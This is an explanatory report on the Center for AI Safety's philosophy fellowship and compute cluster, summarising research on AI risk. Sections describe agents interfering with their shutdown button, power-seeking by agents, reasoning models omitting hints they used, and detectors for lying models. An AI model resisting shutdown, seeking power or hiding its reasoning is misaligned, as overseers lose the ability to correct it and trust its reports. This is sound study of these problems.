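Hong worked on the question of who should get resources if a future AI could get far more well-being out of each unit than a person could. In the draft he posted under the name FSH, he argued that every available theory that values outcomes only by the well-being in them implies that the AI should get everything. He thought this was a reason to look for a better theory. The abstract of the journal version, *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024), makes a small correction by adding that the result holds "at least if we assume consequentialism", the view that one should always bring about the best outcome.

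### Why an agent might resist its off switch

Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each condition is easy to meet alone. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about why it is hard to meet them together.

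A simplified case shows part of the difficulty. Suppose an agent in a factory, given any two outcomes, either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. To leave the shutdown button alone, it has to be indifferent between shutting down now and making, say, 100 parts. But it prefers making more parts to making fewer, so it must prefer making 101 or more to shutting down, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects to make 99 or fewer, it would rather shut down, so it has a reason to press the button itself.

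Thornley showed that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often interfere with their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more now to control whether they are still running in the distant future, because they care more about that future.

The theorems show a designer which assumptions cause the problem, but they don't rule out a solution. Thornley chose to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every option. His February 2023 post, *There are No Coherence Theorems*, had already disputed a common argument that an agent with gaps in its preferences will inevitably make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.

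The later proposal is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*. A trajectory is a course of events, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Under POST, the factory agent prefers 101 parts to 100 if both take the same time, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two runs will prefer whichever one gains an extra part, while an agent that can't rank them may still be unable to after the part is added.

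In 2024 Thornley and four coauthors tried a version of this on simple agents that move around a small grid. They rewarded the agents for choosing unpredictably between shorter and longer runs while still doing well in each, and the agents learned to do so. These agents are much simpler than large language models, though, and a capable model might only appear to have learned this behavior.

### Whether intelligent agents seek power

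Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival and resources. If so, an AI could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a dangerous goal. Much of the case for existential risk relies on this thesis. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) tested it with decision theory.

Gallow imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked whether rationality alone would make it favor some kinds of choices. He found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that give it more options later.

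A choice between two doors illustrates the last bias. One door leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the agent choose among three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, it will take the second door three times out of four. The example doesn't specify the outcomes, so none of them need involve harming or controlling anyone, even though the agent's preference looks like a taste for power.

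Gallow found no general bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as resource acquisition or self-improvement. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent AI would probably lead to catastrophe. He published the paper as *Instrumental Divergence*.

Much depends on whether random desires are a useful model of an AI system's desires. Companies train AI systems for particular jobs, and many of those jobs go better with more money, computing power or influence. The resulting desires might favor power more than random ones would, or less if companies succeed in training against this.

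The philosopher Christian Tarsney took a middle position on the same question in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it often predicts little, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He made an exception for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. People who worry about existential risk have these agents in mind, so Gallow's result is less reassuring about them than about ordinary systems.

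### Agents that plan in plain language

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes the most optimistic of the three arguments. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, memories and plans as text and repeatedly asks a language model what to do next. They argued that this design makes three old alignment problems easier.

- Reward misspecification means rewarding the wrong thing, which leads to the proxy gaming that Intro to ML Safety covers. People can simply tell a language agent its goal.
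- Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns the wrong goal from good training examples. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. A language agent can have "get the coin" written into its instructions.
- Uninterpretability is the difficulty of telling what a neural network is doing. A person can read a language agent's plans.

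They concluded that language agents make it less likely that humanity will lose control of advanced AI. They were right about the direction of the technology, as companies did build their agents on language models. But the argument also requires that the text actually drives the agent's behavior and that the underlying model follows the text.

Later developments have weakened both. From 2024 on, companies trained language models to reason at length by rewarding them for correct answers, which brought reward misspecification back. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time. Readable plans are still better than none, but they are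 weaker evidence than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped.

### Eighteen, 21 or more than 25 papers

On its program page, CAIS counts 18 papers from the fellowship as "soon to be published". It counted 21 in its review of 2023 and more than 25 in 2026. The increase is plausible, since papers take years to appear. Using the 2023 count, the estimated $720,000 in grants comes to about $34,000 a paper.

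The news list on the program page, which stops in October 2023, gives the titles of 13 papers and drafts. Four had been published in journals or accepted by then. Goldstein wrote or co-wrote five of the 13. One of his five, a survey of AI deception with Peter Park and CAIS staff, also appears in CAIS's 2023 review as the center's own research.

The fellows did more than write papers. Sharadin argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most AI research shouldn't be public, and organized a workshop on AI benchmarks in Hong Kong for March 2024. Fellows also obtained $50,000 for a workshop to bring technical and conceptual researchers together. The Center for AI Safety credited them with starting three workshops at leading philosophy conferences and two books. In 2026 it still described a book with Oxford University Press as upcoming.

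The special issue of *Philosophical Studies* may have reached more of the profession. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited it, and it had received more than 30 submissions by the end of 2023. Twelve fellows probably didn't write that many, so other philosophers were evidently working on AI safety too. Thornley and Hong both published their papers in the same journal. For any fellow's paper in the special issue, one editor was a colleague from the program and the other ran the organization that had paid the author. Their acceptance of such a paper is weaker evidence of its quality than acceptance by editors with no such ties.

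Oxford's Global Priorities Institute set out its plans in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, which includes 2023 work by the fellows Gallow, Thornley, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini among its examples of earlier research. Thornley had joined the institute by then, so it was partly citing its own staff.

### Which papers would exist anyway

CAIS has not published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down. Its rules also allowed fellows to bring existing research with them, which makes the fellowship's effect on their work harder to judge.

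Some of the papers would probably have been written without the fellowship. Harding's paper on what it means for a language model to represent something is in her main field, according to MINT Lab's *Jacqueline Harding*. Kirk-Giannini noted when he posted the language agents paper that he and Goldstein wrote it for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They might have entered without CAIS, although seven months of paid time and daily contact with safety researchers probably helped.

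What the fellows did afterward is better evidence. Goldstein researched philosophical logic before AI, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*, and he now studies whether AIs should have rights and whether they threaten humanity. Thornley's publications from 2021 to 2023, as listed in the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*, are mostly about population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people. He was still working on the shutdown problem at MIT three years after the fellowship.

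Even these cases have another explanation. Thornley had already co-written a paper on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, and ChatGPT's release shortly before the fellowship drew many academics toward AI. CAIS also chose people who wanted to work on the subject. The fellowship very likely led some fellows to start this work a year or two earlier, but it is hard to show that they would not have done so without it.

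### Economists and lawyers instead

Zhang wrote in 2022 that CAIS would be excited to repeat the fellowship the next year if it went well. CAIS has called it a success ever since, but never ran it again and now lists it among its past projects. CAIS gave no public reason for not repeating it. Money may have been a reason, since Open Philanthropy made its exit grant two months after the fellowship was due to end.

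The Philosophy Fellowship's successor, the AI and Society Fellowship, ran in San Francisco three years later, from June 1 to August 21, 2026. It was for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields, and CAIS wanted research on who gains from AI, who bears the risks and how governments should respond. Political philosophers could apply, but philosophy was no longer the program's focus. Applicants didn't need experience in AI research.

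The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) lists a stipend of $25,000, or about $8,300 a month, close to the $8,600 a month of 2023. CAIS also paid for travel and for lunch and dinner at the office, but fellows normally had to pay for their own housing, which CAIS had subsidized in 2023. CAIS described the two programs as similar in size, so twelve stipends would have cost about $300,000, less than half the estimate for the philosophers.

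Three months is a short time to learn a field and write a paper, so CAIS asked fellows for initial results that they could later turn into an article, a blog post or a lecture series. It also asked them to give a presentation at a closing workshop.

CAIS has not said publicly who led the fellowship. Phil Lau, a former Google executive whom CAIS hired as vice president of operations in 2026, oversees its program teams, but this doesn't mean that he ran the fellowship. The only fellow known by name is Christian Turner, an associate professor of law who planned to work on AI governance. The University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian* records his selection. The fellowship's page still lists no fellows or results.

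## Free computing for safety researchers

CAIS's other large program of 2023 gave existing safety researchers free use of a compute cluster, a set of linked graphics processors (GPUs). The cluster opened in February. Many safety experiments involve retraining a large language model or examining its internals while it runs. Both can take many GPUs at once, which few university groups can afford. *Center for AI Safety*, a customer story by CAIS's storage software vendor, WEKA, quotes Steven Basart, CAIS's research and development lead. He thought it better for researchers to share one cluster than for each to spend millions on equipment.

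### Why one GPU is not enough

The cluster had 256 A100s, which are data-center GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020. GPUs suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Each of CAIS's A100s had 80 gigabytes of memory, and memory often determines how many GPUs a project needs.

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes, so holding the model takes two A100s. Retraining all of it by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs also have to store the corrections to each parameter and running averages of those corrections. The total is about 1,120 gigabytes, or 14 A100s, not counting the text the model is learning from.

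CAIS uses Oracle's A100 machines, which hold eight GPUs each, so this job needs at least two machines. Their GPUs have to exchange results at every step of training, and on a slow network they would spend most of their time waiting. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* gives the speed between machines as 1,600 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending 140 gigabytes takes 0.7 seconds, compared with almost two minutes on a 10-gigabit office network.

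### Rented machines and a support team

CAIS rents the GPUs from Oracle's cloud service, and its own staff run the cluster and help users. In July 2025 it advertised for an engineer to join them, at $100,000 to $140,000 a year. The duties listed in the Center for AI Safety's *DevOps Engineer* (2025) included working with the cloud provider, helping users with technical problems, reporting on billing and planning for future capacity. The engineer would also work on CAIS's websites.

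Storage became a problem as the cluster grew. Training a model can require reading millions of small files, and Oracle's storage service couldn't look them up fast enough. Researchers also kept their own copies of the same datasets, and one of them unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of artificial data. About 70% of the fast disk space inside the GPU machines sat unused. CAIS installed WEKA's software to pool those disks and set storage limits for researchers. WEKA says this cut the cloud storage bill by 90%.

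A large saving is believable, since CAIS was already paying for the disks. WEKA also claims that the average number of researchers using the cluster at any given time rose from 30 before the change to over 200 after it. That is harder to accept, because CAIS had signed up only about 200 people in total by November 2023, and they can't all have been working at once. Basart's remark that the cluster had over 200 users fits that total better.

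### From application to a running job

CAIS took applications for the cluster mainly from professors because capacity was limited, though others could apply. It names 16 professors among the researchers it has supported, at universities in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea. Their students and staff could also use the cluster.

Projects had to be about ML safety. CAIS referred applicants to Hendrycks's 2021 roadmap and the Intro to ML Safety course for suitable topics, and would consider others if the applicant could explain how the work would make machine learning safer. CAIS interpreted safety broadly. Yizheng Chen and colleagues used the cluster to study how to detect Android malware, which fits the course's material on cyberdefense. Another supported paper, *VisualWebArena*, by Jing Yu Koh and colleagues, tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites.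 It mostly measures what agents can do, and its benefit to safety is indirect.

Next, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Getting Started*, the professor in charge of a project contacted an administrator, and each approved user received a username. Users logged in to a shared entry machine, where they were not allowed to run heavy calculations. From there they submitted jobs to Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, and stated how many GPUs they wanted. A job waited until enough GPUs were free and its priority was high enough, then ran and saved its results to a file.

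According to the Center for AI Safety's *What is Slurm?*, a job's priority depended on its size, how long it had waited and how much its group had used the cluster compared with other groups. CAIS therefore didn't have to judge each day whose experiment mattered more. If two groups submitted the same job at the same time, the one that had used the cluster less would go first. A group that asked for 16 GPUs when it needed only eight lost priority faster and waited longer the next time.

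### How much computing 256 GPUs provide

A year has 8,760 hours, so 256 GPUs could supply 2,242,560 GPU-hours a year. Divided equally among the 200 users of November 2023, that is about 11,200 GPU-hours each, or slightly more than one GPU running day and night. Both figures are upper limits, because machines break down or sit idle between jobs and CAIS's own researchers also use the cluster. Some users would have needed far more than an equal share and others almost none.

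Almost no one could train a large model from scratch. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that training the 70-billion-parameter version took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on the same kind of A100. That would have occupied the whole cluster for more than nine months. But much safety research requires adjusting a finished model to a new task or studying its internal workings, which can take a tiny fraction of that time.

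### What it cost and who paid

Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of CAIS's tax filing for 2023, lists $2.8 million for the cluster and $1.2 million for the rest of CAIS's field-building, including the Philosophy Fellowship and the courses. These amounts are apparently what CAIS spent that year.

The $2.8 million cost, including staff and storage, would have come to $1.25 per GPU-hour if all 256 GPUs had run all year. The cost per hour used must have been higher, since the cluster opened in February and can't have run at full capacity throughout. The average cost per project was about $44,000.

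None of the grants Grantable lists for 2023 and 2024 has the cluster as its stated purpose. Open Philanthropy's general support is the most likely source of the cluster's funding in 2023, because it was by far the largest sum CAIS could spend as it liked. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $1,455,200 that year, given for "Sciences", may also have helped.

### Access narrows

CAIS later closed its application form, and then reopened access only to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

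Those grants included use of the cluster. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, whose researchers would get computing support from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI hype. Adams's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (2025) reported that Kang, of the University of Illinois, planned to measure how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks.

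Schmidt Sciences did not say whether it paid CAIS for the computing. It may well have, since it presented the support as a benefit of its own program and had already funded CAIS's SafeBench prizes. CAIS did not have to review applications itself, because Schmidt Sciences had already chosen the projects. But the free computing went to researchers who had just won grants averaging about $370,000 per project, and young professors without grants, who needed the help more, could no longer apply.

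CAIS still gave the cluster's size as 256 A100 GPUs when it restricted use to Schmidt Sciences' grantees. Its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured the cluster in autumn 2026.

### 109 papers and a survey

| Date | People | Papers in total | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 200 | 32 | 63 projects |
| December 2024 | About 350 | 109 | Over 4,000 citations |

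The number of papers more than tripled in a year, partly because research begun in 2023 took time to appear. The 2023 tax filing has a slightly higher figure, 36, which includes papers still under review.

CAIS surveyed the cluster's users in 2023. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had significantly sped up their work.

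CAIS did not say how many labs replied, and ten would be enough to produce those percentages. Its tax filing attributed the same results to 70% and 30% of "researchers", which makes the sample sound larger, since one lab can have many researchers. The users also had a reason to answer favorably, because CAIS could end their free access to the cluster. Still, the main finding is plausible, since a project that needs 14 A100s can't run on the one or two GPUs in a typical professor's lab. The professor might have done a smaller version of the project, though.

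### The Reversal Curse

One of the best-known papers the cluster supported is *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. They trained language models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models learned to complete these statements in the order they had seen. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they almost never answered correctly, and they were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one.

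The researchers found the same weakness with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. The problem was with facts learned in training, since a model could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt.

Later researchers found ways around the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. Those models did much better on reversed questions. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in missing words in any order instead of predicting the next one, and it beat GPT-4o at completing poems backward. So the curse seems to come largely from training in one direction, and is not a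 general limit of neural networks.

### A lie detector that asks about something else

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector for language models in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). They counted a false answer as a lie if the model could be shown to know the truth. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie about factual questions, then asked it a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. A simple statistical classifier learned to detect from the pattern of answers whether the model had just lied.

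The detector does not need access to the model's internals, so an outsider can use it on a commercial product. It was highly accurate, and it also worked on models and kinds of lies it was not trained on, including lies a model told while acting as a salesperson.

Still, the researchers had asked for most of these lies or trained them into the models. A model that deceives people for its own purposes might not show the same pattern. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested several other detection methods on a wider range of lies. The methods consistently missed some kinds, especially when nothing in the conversation showed that the model was lying.

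### What the number of papers can show

OpenAI never released GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for others to run, so the experiments on those models in both papers must have run on OpenAI's machines. The cluster could have helped only with the parts that used open models such as Meta's Llama. CAIS counts a paper as supported without saying how much of the work used its GPUs, so some of the 109 papers probably depended on the cluster while others barely needed it.

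Hendrycks is an author of eight of the roughly 50 papers that CAIS lists on the cluster's page, so not all of them come from outsiders. CAIS has not said what share of the computing its own team used, so it is hard to tell how much of the $2.8 million supported outside researchers and how much funded CAIS's own work.

The citations are better evidence that other researchers found the work useful. They average about 37 per paper, though a few famous papers, such as those on attacks against chatbots, could account for most of them. One supported paper, *DecodingTrust*, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. But attention from researchers doesn't prove that a paper made AI safer. *Safetywashing*, a CAIS paper that the center counted among its 2024 highlights, argued that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is.

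### An A100 cluster in 2026

The A100 is now an old chip. *Kempner AI Cluster* lists 1,144 GPUs at Harvard's Kempner Institute, most of them newer than the A100, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s. An H100 does a neural network's main calculations up to about three times as fast as an A100. The Center for AI Safety's user guide *GPU jobs* shows an H100 in a sample printout, but the temperature and power readings match those in an A100 printout from another guide. Somebody probably edited the example, so it is weak evidence that the center has newer chips.

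Open models have also grown much larger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, loading it into memory would take 17 A100s, and retraining all of it by the standard method would take about 135, more than half the cluster. Researchers can compress such a model to save memory, but the compressed model is not quite the same system. The cluster remains useful for smaller open models, which are enough for many studies of how language models represent facts or how training changes their behavior.

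More GPUs wouldn't help outside researchers study the strongest models of 2026, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep those models' parameters private. Researchers can only send the models questions through the companies' own services, so they need credits to pay for the questions and sometimes special permission from the company. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists a Schmidt Sciences call that offers such credits, along with either money for computing or the use of Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources.
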